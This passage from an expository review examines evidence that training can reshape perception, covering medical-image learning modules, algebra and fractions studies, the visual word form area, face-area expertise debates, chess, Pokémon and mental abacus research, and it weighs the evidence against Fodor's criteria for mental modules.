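Compared with their own first test, the residents who used the module improved by an effect size of 5.4 immediately afterwards and 2.7 after six months. But the other residents also improved over those six months, so comparing the two groups' gains gives a better estimate of what the module added. Romito and colleagues found gains of 28 points with the module and 10 without, an effect size of 0.97, which is still large.

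Four faculty members, certified specialists in this kind of ultrasound, scored 75% on their first attempt, although the researchers had chosen easily recognisable cases. Specialists presumably do better with their own patients, so they probably lost some points because the test was unfamiliar. Residents who had just finished the module already knew the format, which may help explain why they scored as high as the specialists.

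Researchers in Montreal ran a stricter trial and found no lasting benefit. They randomly assigned 52 medical students and new residents to a 96-case module or to no training. Participants estimated from ultrasound videos what percentage of the blood in the heart's main pumping chamber leaves with each beat. Immediately after training, the typical error was 6.1 percentage points in the trained group and 9.0 in the untrained group. Six months later it was 10.0 in both, though only 30 people took the final test. The trained group had not become faster either.

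This module did not adapt to the learner, and a percentage is harder to judge than the difference between distinct diseases. Even so, the loss is a problem for Kellman and Massey's view that perceptual learning typically resists forgetting. Spreading out the practice might help. Veeva's trial listing *Online perceptual modules and spaced learning* describes a plan to give students several short sessions over about a month.

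### Who tests the modules, and against what

Unlike the Montreal trial, every study of adaptive modules in the 2026 review of art observation reported excellent diagnostic accuracy. Results this uniform may mean that failures go unpublished. Kellman or Krasne took part in several of the studies, and Kellman and Massey state that Insight Learning Technology holds a patent on features of the technology. Kellman and Krasne's 2018 article mentions patents in its acknowledgements but declares no conflicts of interest. None of this makes the results wrong, but it makes independent trials more valuable.

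Some independent studies report gains without showing what the module itself contributed. In *Perceptual learning modules in undergraduate dermatology teaching* (Salava and Salmela, 2022), 39 students used modules before, during and at the end of a dermatology course. They became more accurate, but they were also taking the course. *Perceptual learning enhances diabetic retinopathy detection skills in novice optometry students* (Choi, Chan and Yau, 2026) reports that students became better at spotting eye damage caused by diabetes. AuntMinnie's *Peripheral vision training improves lesion detection* describes a 2025 experiment in which Fenghong Wang and colleagues trained 30 people with either the centre or the edges of their vision blocked. Training peripheral vision reportedly helped them find lesions, which would fit the idea that radiologists rely on taking in the whole image.

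Other trials compare the training with ordinary teaching, which is the comparison that matters to a medical school. In *Training visual pattern recognition in ophthalmology*, Ahmad, Ashraf and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned medical students to an adaptive module or a narrated video lecture on the optic nerve. *Randomized comparison of gamified mobile app–based training versus conventional learning* (2026) describes a trial in which researchers in Leipzig tossed a coin to assign each third-year student to a phone app or a written script for learning to spot air around the lung on a chest X-ray. The main outcome is the change in accuracy from before to after training. Both groups studied the same problem, so a difference between them would be harder to attribute to extra study than the gains in Montreal, where the control group had no teaching.

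## Can students learn to see the structure of algebra?

Algebra seems a less obvious subject for the training that works with tissue slides and ultrasound videos, because the marks in an equation are easy to make out and their meaning is a matter of convention. But Kellman and Massey think first-year algebra students took about 28 seconds over problems such as x + 4 = 12 because they had trouble seeing the structure of equations.

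The 28 seconds is an average that probably includes harder equations. Kellman, Massey and colleagues (2008), in *Perceptual learning and the technology of expertise*, gave a similar test to 30 students, who averaged 24.7 seconds. Nine of its 17 equations needed two steps, as in 4 = 2t/3, where the student can multiply by 3 and then divide by 2. The students had scratch paper, so they presumably spent some of the time writing. No experienced adults took the test for comparison, though few would need 25 seconds for such problems.

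### Why symbols are a task for perception

Someone has to explain to students that a plus sign means add, because its shape doesn't show this. Kellman and Massey accept that, but they claim that the arrangement of symbols carries information that a reader has to pick up. In 2x² − x + 2x − 1, the reader must notice that the raised 2 applies only to the x before it and that 2x is one unit, and must ignore the size and colour of the print. A practised reader may also notice that the expression equals (2x − 1)(x + 1). A student can recite the rule behind this, a(b + c) = ab + ac, and still not see where to use it.

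In many theories of mathematical reasoning, vision only turns the written marks into an ordered string of symbols, and the mind then applies the rules of algebra to that string. Landy and Goldstone (2007), in *How Abstract Is Symbolic Thought?*, call this a two-stage account. On this account, size, colour and spacing are discarded after the first stage, so they shouldn't affect which operation a person does first.

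### How spacing changes the order of operations

Landy and Goldstone tested this prediction with undergraduates, who judged whether equations were true for all values of the letters. One equation had this form:

a + b × c + d = c + d × a + b

If a, b, c and d are 1, 2, 3 and 4, the equation a + b × c + d = c + d × a + b is false. Multiplication comes before addition, so the left side is 1 + 6 + 4 = 11 and the right side is 3 + 4 + 2 = 9. A person who wrongly adds first gets 3 × 7 = 21 on the left and 7 × 3 = 21 on the right, and will call the equation true. In half of the test equations, as in this one, the order of operations decided the answer. The others, such as a + b × c + d = d + c × b + a, gave the same answer in either order.

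The experimenters then changed the gaps between the symbols. Some layouts supported the correct order and others worked against it:

`a   +   b×c   +   d`

`a+b   ×   c+d`

The instructions included a reminder of the order of operations, and participants saw a tick or cross after every answer. Each person judged 240 test equations, with 60 unrelated ones mixed in to discourage shortcuts. Landy and Goldstone excluded seven people who scored below 60% on normally spaced equations and analysed the results of the other 44.

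When the order of operations mattered, participants got 93.7% right with helpful spacing. With misleading spacing, their accuracy was 38.7 points lower, at about 55%, when guessing would give 50%. All but one of the 44 participants did better on these equations with helpful spacing. On equations where the order didn't matter, misleading spacing lowered accuracy by only 2 points. Odd spacing can't simply have made the symbols harder to read or remember, because that would have hurt performance on both kinds of equation.

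Wide gaps might still have reminded people of brackets, so three more experiments grouped the symbols by placing ovals around pairs, giving neighbouring terms the same shape, or using letters that are neighbours in the alphabet. In r + s × b + c, for instance, the alphabet pairs r with s and b with c, which favours adding first. The ovals had a strong effect and the other two groupings had smaller ones. In the alphabet experiment, 36 people were more accurate when the grouping was helpful, 14 were more accurate when it was misleading, and 15 did equally well. Landy and Goldstone admit that spacing and the three other groupings could work for different reasons.

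Participants kept making these errors even though they knew that spacing was irrelevant and received constant feedback. The effect resembles the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equal lines still look unequal after people measure them. But the effect weakened with practice, and by the end of the spacing experiment the gap between helpful and misleading layouts had fallen to 14 points. What people know therefore does gradually influence how they group an equation.

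Landy and Goldstone propose that people reason directly about the groups of symbols they see, and break a group into single symbols only when they have to. These groups may come partly from experience and partly from the general tendency to see close things as belonging together. In a separate study of handwritten arithmetic and typed statements in formal logic, Landy and Goldstone (2007) found that people's own notation has a spatial structure. People tend to leave less space around a multiplication sign than around a plus sign, so ordinary writing gives readers a usable cue to grouping.

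However, a model based only on vision could not account for all the patterns in the data when Landy, Jones and Goldstone (2008) tested one in *How the appearance of an operator affects its formal precedence*. The model predicts where people look in an arithmetic problem. As it predicted, multiplication signs drew attention more readily than plus signs did, and narrow gaps drew people's gaze much as multiplication signs did.

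These experiments show that vision takes part in algebra, but not that practice changes vision. *Mastering algebra retrains the visual system to perceive hierarchical structure in equations* comes closer to testing that. It relies on object-based attention, the tendency to attend more easily to two parts of one object than to parts of two objects. People who had mastered the order of operations treated sub-expressions, such as the two factors of a product, as single objects. Some of those who had not mastered it grouped the symbols around the plus signs instead, the error that leads a student to answer 2 instead of 8 for 4 + 4/2 + 2.

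The title's claim that algebra "retrains" vision is stronger than the evidence, because the study compared people who knew the syntax with people who did not. People who readily see such groups may find algebra easier to learn. Researchers would have to train people to find out whether training causes the change.

### Training students to recognise legal steps

The Algebraic Transformations PLM applies the PLM method of many short classification trials to equations. Kellman, Massey and Son (2009), in *Perceptual Learning Modules in Mathematics*, reported the study that Kellman and Massey later described in most detail. Forty-two eighth and ninth graders used the module for two sessions of 40 minutes. A trial went as follows:

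1. The student saw a target equation, for example 6y + 5x − 20 = 43, with four other equations below it.
2. The student chose the one that followed from the target by a legal step. Here it was 6y − 20 = 43 − 5x, which results from subtracting 5x from both sides. The wrong choices contained plausible errors. One ended in 43 + 5x, with the wrong sign, and another in 43 − x − 5, as if 5x were x and 5 added together.
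3. The program told the student whether the answer was correct. After an error, a further screen drew attention to the part of the equation that had changed.

Students never solved an equation during the training. They did so only in tests before and after it.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Correct choices in the module | 57% | 85% |
| Time per choice | almost 12 s | about 7 s |
| Time to solve an equation | about 28 s | about 12.5 s |

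The figures for the module come from the students' first and last trials. Kellman and Massey say time per choice fell by about 55%, but a drop from 12 to 7 seconds is about 42%. The time to solve an equation did fall by 55%. Two weeks later students were even slightly faster, and their accuracy on equations, already high at the start, may have risen a little.

Kellman and Massey mention no untrained comparison group, so the cause of the improvement is uncertain. Students may have done better on the second test partly because they had already solved equations on a computer against the clock. Ordinary lessons could also have contributed to the result after two weeks.

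The two earlier experiments by Kellman and colleagues had no untrained group either. In one, the 30 students went from 24.7 seconds per equation to 13.2 after training, and their accuracy hardly changed. In the other, 83 students became about 32% faster and were still that much faster three weeks later, with accuracy steady at about 65%. The students had not simply learned to hurry, since hurrying would have produced more errors. But the size of the gain varied a good deal between experiments, and in the larger one only 32 of the 83 students reached the module's standard for accuracy and speed in the time available.

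The training may also have taught algebraic procedures. In the 2008 version, a student who made an error had to say which operation had turned one equation into the other.

A later experiment, reported in *Perceptual Learning in Mathematics Produces Durable Encoding Improvements*, dealt with part of this problem. One group used the module, while a control group saw the same equations equally often but did a task that didn't require attention to their structure. The researchers used methods from laboratory studies of vision to test for lasting changes in how people took in equations, and concluded that the module had produced them. If so, seeing equations isn't enough, and learners have to do a task that depends on the equations' structure. This agrees with Shiu and Pashler's finding that observers who attended to the brightness of lines did not get better at judging their tilt.

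After 80 minutes of training, the algebra students still needed about seven seconds to match one equation with another. None of them came near the half-second that Fodor's examples suggest for a mental module. They had become more fluent, but they did not yet have a native representation of algebra.

### Fractions and the value of extra practice

The fractions module had a better test, because it included a comparison group. The module addressed students' confusion between two kinds of problem. In one, cats caught 70 mice, which was 5/7 of the mice in a neighbourhood, so there were 98 mice in all. In the other, 5/7 of a school's 70 computer mice are blue, so 50 are blue. Both problems use 5/7 and 70, but students have to find the whole in the first and the part in the second. Kellman and colleagues often saw students complain that a teacher had set the same problem twice.

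In the module, students matched a problem in one form with the same problem in another, such as a sentence with a divided strip or with a calculation. They did not have to work out an answer. The 76 participants were seventh graders at a city school in a low-income area, and all of them received 16 lessons on fractions. The researchers assigned them at random to three groups, with similar average scores at the start. One group had only the lessons. The other two also used the module, either starting with unit fractions such as 1/7 or with all kinds of fraction mixed from the beginning. These are their scores on open-ended word problems:

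| Group | Before | Immediately after | Nine weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lessons only | 26% | 44% | 40% |
| Lessons and module, unit fractions first | 30% | 57% | 48% |
| Lessons and module, mixed fractions | 28% | 57% | 55% |

On the test as a whole, both module groups gained reliably more than the lessons-only group at first, but after nine weeks only the group that had practised mixed fractions was still reliably ahead. The students had never solved word problems in the module, so recognising the structure of a problem apparently helped them solve it.

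But the module groups also spent more time on fractions. Depending on their progress, students in the mixed group had between 2 and 13 extra sessions of 30 to 40 minutes, while the lessons-only group had no further teaching. The experiment therefore shows that adding the module to lessons helped, but not whether the same hours of ordinary exercises would have helped as much. The difference between the two module groups is harder to explain by time alone, which suggests that varied examples matter.

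IES, the research arm of the US Department of Education, funded a larger randomised trial of the modules in schools, which took account of students' earlier scores on state tests. Students who used the modules did significantly better than the control group on three of four modules in the first year's intake and on two in the second.

Kellman and Massey have a commercial interest in these results. eSchool News' *New math software targets ‘perceptual learning’* (2012) reported that they had co-founded Insight Learning Technology, which was about to sell three mathematics modules. The Kellman Lab's publication list, which runs to 2025, has no titles on school mathematics modules after 2016, and most of the lab's later training studies concern medicine. Most of the evidence for the central claim about algebra still comes from small studies by the people who developed the method.

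### Moving symbols by hand

Other software lets students move algebraic symbols on screen. In Graspable Math, a student can drag a term from one side of an equation to the other, and the program changes its sign. In *From Here to There*, a game based on the same idea, students turn one expression into another by legal moves. Its designers drew on theories of perceptual learning and of how bodily action supports thought. Students who move symbols often enough might learn to move them in imagination, as users of a mental abacus move imagined beads.

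In a randomised trial in autumn 2019, 475 middle-school students had four half-hour sessions with either the game or online problem sets that offered hints and feedback. Both groups came to understand equivalence better, and the game group scored higher at the end. This comparison is more demanding than the one in the fractions experiment because both groups practised mathematics for the same time.

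A much larger trial, published in 2023, randomly assigned more than 3,600 seventh graders in ten schools to *From Here to There*, another algebra game called *DragonBox 12+*, problems with immediate feedback, or an active control program. The students had nine half-hour sessions between September 2020 and March 2021. Those who used either game scored significantly higher than the control group. Immediate feedback made no significant difference.

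The trial is better evidence that the games help than that perceptual learning is the reason. The researchers had expected *From Here to There* to help more than *DragonBox* because it was based on perceptual learning, yet both games beat the control. Students might have benefited from the way the games present algebra, or might have worked harder because they were playing. The trial measured algebraic understanding with test scores, which can't show whether students saw equations differently. Its final analysis also included only 1,850 students, about half of those assigned, and the comparison would be biased if weaker students dropped out of one condition more than another. The pandemic also makes it hard to know how far the result applies to normal school years.

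Trials of this length are useful because few studies had looked at whether visual cues such as spacing and coloured symbols affect learning and retention in mathematics, according to *Data from the Effects of Congruent and Incongruent Perceptual Cues*. Helpful spacing may improve a student's immediate performance, but a student who comes to depend on it could do worse without it. For similar reasons, some mathematics educators have argued that teaching should discourage visual strategies altogether. The alternative is to train students until they see the correct groups of symbols.

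### Perception or fast thinking?

A person could accept all these results and still deny that the students learned to perceive anything new. On a traditional view, we perceive only colours, edges and sounds, and grasp anything abstract by thinking. The students would then be using rules they already knew, only faster, much as adults recall 7 × 8.

The psychologist Lawrence Barsalou rejected this division in 1999 with his theory of perceptual symbol systems, which holds that thinking consists of partly re-running stored sensory experiences. On this theory, thinking of a car reactivates some of the brain activity from seeing, hearing or driving cars. Abstract ideas, including mathematical ones, are perceptual too.

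Kellman and Massey share Barsalou's wish to unite perception and thought, but they think his theory cannot explain abstraction. They take up an objection that Stellan Ohlsson and Barbara Landau raised in 1999. A memory of water heating on a stove might help a student understand a positive slope, since the temperature rises with time. But the memory also contains the stove, the steam and the noise, and something has to pick out the one relation that makes it an example of slope. Students can also understand a negative slope between interest rates and the number of new businesses, a relation they have never seen or heard. Ohlsson adds that some categories, such as furniture and tools, have no visible feature common to all their members.

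Kellman and Massey answer that perception is itself abstract, since it picks up relations and isn't tied to one sense. They draw on the psychologist Albert Michotte, who argued that people see causation directly, although it has no colour or brightness. If people can see that one thing made another move, they may also learn to see that a term has crossed the equals sign.

The risk is that "perception" then covers every quick grasp of a relation, and the claim that algebra is perceptual becomes true by definition. Kellman and colleagues half concede this in a note to their 2008 paper, where they allow readers who find the word too narrow to say "structural learning" or "pattern recognition" instead. That makes part of the dispute verbal. But the accounts also lead to different expectations about transfer, at least if one applies them to algebra in the most natural way:

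| Account | What practice improves | Where the gain should transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Fast use of rules | Speed with known rules | Any problem that needs the practised rules, whatever it looks like |
| Barsalou's perceptual symbols | The store of sensory experiences | Mostly problems that resemble practised ones |
| Kellman and Massey's abstract perception | The pickup of relations | New problems with the same structure, even in another format |

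The fast-rules account has trouble explaining the effects of appearance. The equations x − 4 = 8 and 8 = x − 4 are algebraically equivalent, yet students generally took markedly longer to complete the module when it required them to move terms in both directions. Kellman and colleagues suspect that years of seeing x on the left had taught students a pattern that no teacher intended. Landy and Goldstone's spacing effects are also a problem for the account if it assumes that the rules work on a bare string of symbols.

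Transfer to unfamiliar problems is harder for Barsalou's theory to explain. Some of the 30 students in the 2008 experiment practised only subtraction or only division and were then tested on all four operations. Their solving times improved about as much on the operations they had not practised as on the one they had. The fractions group transferred what they learned from matching strips and sentences to solving problems, but their lessons had taught them to connect these forms, so the module may not account for all of the transfer.

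Kellman and Massey's account fits both sets of findings best, partly because it makes the loosest predictions. It allows appearance to matter and gains to spread beyond it, but doesn't predict how far. The improvement on unpractised operations could also mean that students had only become used to the test, and the experiment had no untrained group to rule this out. A sharper test would train students on equations in one notation, then show them the same structures in an unfamiliar notation, too briefly for any calculation. A control group would practise solving equations for the same time. If only the first group could recognise the structures in the new notation, faster use of rules would no longer be a good explanation.

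## Does training build a specialised mental module in the brain?

Reading is the most likely example of a mental module built by practice, if practice can build one at all. Most literate adults have read almost daily since childhood, whereas the algebra students trained for 80 minutes.

### The visual word form area

In people who can read, a small region on the underside of the brain's left hemisphere, called the visual word form area, responds strongly to written words. Dehaene (2013) writes in *Inside the Letterbox* that readers of Japanese, Hebrew, English and Italian all use it. *Individual variation in the functional lateralization of human ventral temporal cortex* reports that virtually all readers have a region that responds preferentially to words, and that illiterate people do not. Its exact size and position vary from person to person.

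Illiterate adults differ from literate ones in schooling as well as reading. To separate the two, Dehaene, Pegado and colleagues (2010), in *How Learning to Read Changes the Cortical Networks for Vision and Language*, scanned 63 Portuguese and Brazilian adults. Ten were illiterate, 22 had learned to read as adults without going to school as children, and 31 had learned at school. In one task, participants watched for a star while strings of letters, faces, houses and tools appeared on a screen. Nobody had to read the letters, but the visual word form area responded to them more strongly in faster readers. Reading performance accounted for 46.5% of the variation in this response between people. The link also held among the 32 unschooled people alone, so adults can develop the response without childhood schooling.

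People who learn to read as adults may still differ from those who never do. Boltzmann and Rüsseler (2013), in *Training-related changes in early visual processing of functionally illiterate adults*, therefore followed 20 adults with very poor reading skills through an intensive literacy course. They measured the N170, an electrical brain response about 170 milliseconds after an image appears. The N170 to words grew over the course, but did not change in ten similar adults who took no course or in 14 regular readers.

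The Brazilian adult learners in Dehaene's study used a wider brain network for reading than schooled people do. It spanned both hemispheres and included areas that other research links to slow, effortful reading. The word region's response rose steeply with basic literacy and then levelled off, so a strong response there does not show that someone reads fluently.

Literacy also changed responses in the primary visual cortex, which seems largely unchanged by practice in most laboratory tasks. Good readers responded more strongly to horizontal checkerboards, which cover the strip of the visual field where a line of print falls, but not to vertical ones. The scanner measures changes in blood flow, so it can't show whether the cells themselves had changed or were receiving stronger signals from higher areas.

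A patient known as SV provides evidence that reading depends on this part of the brain. In *Intracerebral Electrical Stimulation of the Left Occipito-Temporal Cortex Induces Pure Alexia*, she named 51 of 52 letters shown at almost two per second. When doctors electrically stimulated one site there, she named only 17 of 52, though she noticed no distortion in the letters. A specific pattern of breakdown is another of Fodor's nine marks of a mental module.

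The region's role does not depend on the look of ordinary letters. *Massive cortical reorganization in sighted Braille readers* reports that Braille words activated it after sighted people took a course in reading Braille by touch. Martin, Durisko and colleagues (2019), in *The VWFA Is the Home of Orthographic Learning*, taught people a script in which pictures of houses stood for English sounds. Houses normally activate a different region, but the word region took on the new script, as the title indicates. Mitchell, Fuentes-Jimenez and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Word Form Area demonstrates individual and task-agnostic consistency but inter-individual variability*, describe a continuing debate over whether the region encodes the visual features of text or responds to the task of reading.

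### Reused cortex and its limits

Dehaene and the neurologist Laurent Cohen proposed the neuronal recycling hypothesis to explain why the word region lies in nearly the same place in everyone. Under this hypothesis, a cultural invention such as reading must use a "neuronal niche", meaning existing circuits that have a similar function and are plastic enough to change. The word region fits because neighbouring tissue already recognises complex shapes regardless of size or position. *The inferior temporal cortex is a potential cortical precursor of orthographic processing* reports that a similar area in monkeys with no training in letters might already support part of the processing of written words.

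The hypothesis implies that a domain with no close relative among older abilities might never become native, however long people practised, because the old function constrains what the brain can easily learn. But nobody has an independent measure of how close two functions are, so it is easy to say after the fact that a successful skill was close to an older function and an unsuccessful one was not.

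A more testable prediction is that words compete with other images for space in the brain. Dehaene and colleagues compared the illiterate participants with schooled readers from similar social backgrounds. In the readers, the site of the word region responded less to faces. The effect was modest and appeared mainly in people who had learned to read as children, and the strongest face responses nearby did not change.

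Later studies found less sign of competition. Hervais-Adelman, Kumar and colleagues (*Learning to read recycles visual cortical networks without destruction*, 2019) scanned people ranging from completely illiterate to highly literate, and found that literacy did not shrink the response to other images. Falk Huettig, who worked on the study, describes the word region as "overlaid" on its neighbours in *Learning to read boosts the visual brain*, a release from the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics.

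Only a randomised trial can show that reading instruction itself causes such changes. *Reading instruction causes changes in category-selective visual cortex* (Yeatman, McCloy and colleagues, 2024) reports one with five-year-olds who could not yet read. For two weeks, three hours a day, one group learned letters and their sounds while the other practised spoken language. Before training, the region that typically becomes selective for words responded about equally to words, faces and cars. After training, the groups differed in how strongly it responded to words relative to cars, mainly because its response to words had fallen in the spoken-language group. The letter group did not yet have a region that preferred words. Among these children, a larger response to words went with a larger response to faces, which is the opposite of what we would expect if words and faces competed for the same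 cortex.

Two weeks may be too short for competition to appear. In *The emergence of the visual word form*, Dehaene-Lambertz, Monzalvo and Dehaene (2018) scanned ten six-year-olds six or seven times before and during their first school year. According to *A unified model for cross-modal plasticity and skill acquisition*, studies that followed schoolchildren found that responses to words developed in areas that had previously preferred tools or limbs.

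Learning to read may also weaken some visual abilities. Readers must learn that b and d are different letters, although for most purposes an object and its mirror image are the same thing. In *A cultural side effect*, mirroring one of two pictures barely interfered with illiterate adults' judgements that both showed the same familiar object, but it interfered more with literate adults' judgements. There is good evidence that reading reuses older visual abilities, but it is less clear how much it weakens them.

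### Faces or expertise in general?

The fusiform face area is a region on the underside of the brain that responds more to faces than to most other things. Nancy Kanwisher, who named it with her colleagues in 1997, regards it as specialised for faces. Isabel Gauthier and her colleagues hold that it serves any domain in which a person has learned to tell similar individuals apart, and that faces are just the domain in which nearly everyone is an expert. If Gauthier is right, a chess player or a radiologist could come to use the same region through practice.

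Gauthier's group tested this with Greebles, computer-drawn figures that belong to families and have individual names. Novices practised until they could identify an individual Greeble as quickly as its family. Chudnoff (2019) notes in *Two Kinds of Cognitive Expertise* that expert birdwatchers show the same sign of expertise, recognising a robin as a robin at least as fast as they recognise it as a bird. In the 1999 brain-imaging study, practice increased the response of the right hemisphere's face areas to upright Greebles compared with upside-down ones. These areas also responded more in experts than in novices when people merely looked at Greebles.

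One objection is that Greebles look like faces, with parts that stick out from a body in a roughly symmetrical arrangement. *Toward a unified model of face and object recognition* mentions later experiments suggesting that face-like features in the training objects had activated the region. Practice may have taught people to use their existing face mechanism on objects that suit it. The objection is weaker for cars, which also produce a raised response in car experts.

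Another objection is that experts pay more attention to what they know about. In 2010 Assaf Harel and colleagues scanned car experts. When cars mattered to the task, the experts' response was stronger than the novices' across much of the visual cortex and beyond it, so the effect was not confined to the face area. When the cars were irrelevant, most of the difference vanished, whereas a mental module should respond whether or not the person is interested in its input.

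Behavioural evidence is mixed too. In 1986 Diamond and Carey reported that dog experts had as much trouble with upside-down dogs as people have with upside-down faces, but *Beyond perceptual expertise* notes that a later attempt failed to replicate this. Supporters of the expertise view reply in *Interaction between perceptual and cognitive processing well acknowledged in perceptual expertise research* that they never thought the face area was the only one that matters. They cite raised responses in the face area for cars, birds, Digimon cartoon characters, chess and Greebles. Finer scans have suggested that this area contains several centres with different preferences, in which case both sides could be partly right.

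The least disputed finding about trained perception in general is that experience changes responses in high-level visual cortex. At most, the Greeble studies show that a few hours of training can extend the use of an existing specialised area, not that it creates a new one.

### Chess players in the scanner

In *Mechanisms and Neural Basis of Object and Pattern Recognition*, Bilalić, Langner and colleagues (2010) studied expertise with chess positions, which look nothing like faces. They scanned eight Experts, with an average rating of 2108, and 15 occasional players as they looked at boards from masters' games and boards with randomly placed pieces. In the chess task, participants said whether a board had exactly four knights and bishops in total. In the control task, they said whether the same board had exactly 15 pieces, which requires no knowledge of chess.

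The Experts were about twice as fast as novices in the chess task but no faster in the control task. On normal boards, the Experts looked near the relevant pieces from their first eye movement, while novices did not. During the first second, normal boards activated the Experts' collateral sulci, a pair of grooves on the underside of the brain, more than random boards did. Novices showed no such difference.

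These grooves lie partly in a region that responds to places and scenes. Bilalić and colleagues compare a chess position to a furnished room, in which people know roughly where to expect the light switch. The chess players may therefore have reused tissue that processes the layout of scenes, as Dehaene's hypothesis predicts. Recognising single pieces involved other areas, including one on the left side that responds to tools. *The temporo-parietal junction contributes to global gestalt perception* reports a stronger response to chess, but not to faces, in experts' right temporo-parietal junction, an area towards the back of the brain. Chess skill seems to draw on several regions, none of which serves chess alone.

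The difference between normal and random boards disappeared in the control task, which used the same boards. This counts against an automatic mechanism. Experts did tend to make more mistakes on normal boards in that task, as if familiar patterns were distracting them, but this wasn't statistically significant.

Bilalić's group got a different result in 2011, when they looked specifically at the fusiform face area. This area was more active in experts than in novices when they saw full boards from real games. In experts alone, it responded differently to normal and random boards, whatever the task. The 2010 analysis had searched the whole brain with a strict statistical threshold, which can miss a modest difference in one area. The later result is the best evidence from imaging that part of chess perception runs automatically. It also supports Gauthier's view, because a chessboard has no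 face-like features.

An eye-tracking study by Bilalić, Peter McLeod and Fernand Gobet also suggests that familiar chess patterns can draw players' attention against their wishes. They gave strong players problems like Saariluoma's, with a familiar route to checkmate and a shorter one, and asked for the shortest. Players who had found the familiar route said they were looking for a better one, but their eyes kept returning to the squares that mattered for the first.

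### Radiologists and the face area

In 2009 Erin Harley and colleagues scanned radiologists' brains as they looked for abnormalities in chest X-rays. The better a radiologist did, the more active the right fusiform face area was. Better performers had less activity in another object-recognition area, on the side of the left hemisphere. The finding is correlational, so the fusiform activity might reflect a more confident or attentive reading of the image.

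In 2016 a group led by Bilalić compared radiologists with medical students, using the pattern of activity across the face area instead of its overall strength. The pattern distinguished X-rays from other images better in radiologists than in students. In the radiologists, the patterns for faces also helped to pick out X-rays. This suggests that practice gives the region a more distinct response to X-rays, but the region still responds to faces, and the results do not show that radiologists depend on it. A stronger test would be to disrupt the region and see whether radiologists' first impressions got worse, as SV's reading did under electrical stimulation.

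### Is chess skill perceptual or cognitive?

In his 2017 book *The Neuroscience of Expertise*, Bilalić classes radiology as perceptual expertise and chess as cognitive expertise. A radiologist's main task is to find something in an image. Bilalić says that perceiving the position is not enough to win a chess game, and a player also has to recall stored positions and imagine how the game might continue.

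Chudnoff argues that "cognitive expertise" lumps together expertise in forming impressions, or how things strike a person, and expertise in performing actions. Impressions can be sensory, like a radiologist's sense that an X-ray is abnormal, or intellectual. For example, a physicist sees at once that a problem is about the conservation of energy, while a novice notices only that it involves a slope. Actions can be bodily, like typing, or mental, like multiplying large numbers in one's head. The physicist's skill is more like the radiologist's than like mental arithmetic, although the usual scheme calls both it and mental arithmetic cognitive.

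On this distinction, a chess master's immediate grasp of a position is an impression, and search is a mental action. Bilalić's remark about winning games is about search, so it leaves open whether the grasp is perceptual. The evidence is mixed. In recall experiments, masters do worse on mirrored boards, which suggests that the patterns they know are tied to what the eye sees, but they play almost as well blindfolded. Their impressions may start out sensory and become abstract enough that masters can have them without seeing the board.

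Chudnoff's division also explains why chess studies give conflicting results about perception. A recall test mostly measures the impression, while a game measures both the impression and the action.

### Childhood Pokémon

The clearest evidence that an arbitrary set of pictures can reshape visual cortex comes from a study of people who played Pokémon as children. In 2019 Jesse Gomez, Michael Barnett and Kalanit Grill-Spector scanned 11 adults who had started playing the video game between the ages of five and eight, and 11 who had not played it as children. Players learn to tell apart and name a large cast of small cartoon creatures.

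Activity patterns in high-level visual cortex distinguished Pokémon from other images better in the players than in the novices. The players' stronger response to Pokémon appeared consistently in a groove called the occipitotemporal sulcus. Gomez and colleagues attribute this location to how the players had looked at Pokémon as children. The image of a Pokémon on a small handheld screen falls on the centre of the retina, and this part of the cortex mainly handles central vision. People learning to read also use central vision to look at letters, which may help explain why the word region lies nearby.

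The result fits the idea of reuse, in which the existing layout of the visual system determines where the brain can represent a new category. But the players had chosen the game themselves, and the study did not include people who took it up as adults. A cortical preference for Pokémon also does not show that the players recognise them automatically, as readers recognise words.

### The imagined abacus

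Some people trained on an abacus learn to calculate on an imagined one. Each column of a Japanese abacus stands for a digit, with one bead above a bar worth five and four beads below it worth one each. Seven is shown by pushing the upper bead and two lower ones against the bar. To add 4 to 8, the user adds one bead in the tens column and takes six away from the ones column, which has no room for four more. This leaves 12. Practised users imagine these moves, often while making small finger movements.

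Michael Frank and David Barner studied children in India who calculated with an imagined abacus. Their 2012 paper concluded that users hold the abacus in visual working memory as a set of columns, each a unit with its own internal structure. A column works rather like a chunk in chess. Visual memory can hold only a few chunks, which limits how large a number a user can picture. Distracting users with language disturbed their calculation relatively little, which suggests that they represent exact numbers without words.

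Mental abacus is a new format for number, and it can be taught. In a later trial, Barner, Frank and colleagues randomly assigned 204 Indian schoolchildren to three years of abacus training or extra ordinary maths lessons. The abacus group became better at arithmetic, but its basic abilities, such as working memory, did not improve. Children who started with better spatial working memory benefited more. The technique appears to put number into a form that an existing visual system can handle, and to be limited by that system's capacity.

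### How the four skills compare on Fodor's marks

The table compares the skills on the five marks that matter most for trained perception.

| Fodor's mark | Reading | Chess recognition | First impression of an X-ray | Mental abacus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Yes | Yes, for familiar patterns | Yes | No, several steps |
| Automatic operation | Yes | Partly | Doubtful | No |
| Restriction to one domain | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
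| Closure to other knowledge | Partly | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| Dedicated brain tissue | Mostly | No | No | No |

Reading comes closest to being a specialised module. Fluent adults read automatically, so the word "red" printed in blue slows them down when they try to name the ink colour. It is less certain that reading is closed off from the rest of what a person knows. In the study by Dehaene and colleagues, deciding whether a spoken sound was a real word activated the word region in participants who could read. Knowledge of language can therefore affect activity in this region, although this does not show that a reader's beliefs change how letters look. The region is also only mostly dedicated to words, since it still responds strongly to faces and tools.

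Chess recognition is fast and specialised, but imaging results conflict on how automatic it is. Radiologists get a first impression in a fraction of a second, but what they notice depends on what they are looking for. The mental abacus fully meets only one of the criteria for a module. Users decide when to start it, and it uses general visual memory. Closure in Fodor's sense concerns whether other knowledge can influence the result, so users' resistance to distraction by language is not an example of it.

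Even reading doesn't meet Fodor's condition that mental modules develop on an inborn schedule. The developmental psychologist Annette Karmiloff-Smith rejected that condition, arguing in *Beyond Modularity* (1992) that mental modules can result from development. On her view, infants start with biases towards certain kinds of input, and brain areas that at first respond to many things gradually specialise through use.

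Reading fits this pattern well. Young children read with a broad network in both hemispheres, which narrows towards the word region as they improve. In Yeatman's five-year-olds, that region did not respond preferentially to words before they were taught to read. If modules can develop this way, reading is a strong candidate for one, and the question for any other skill is how specialised it has become.

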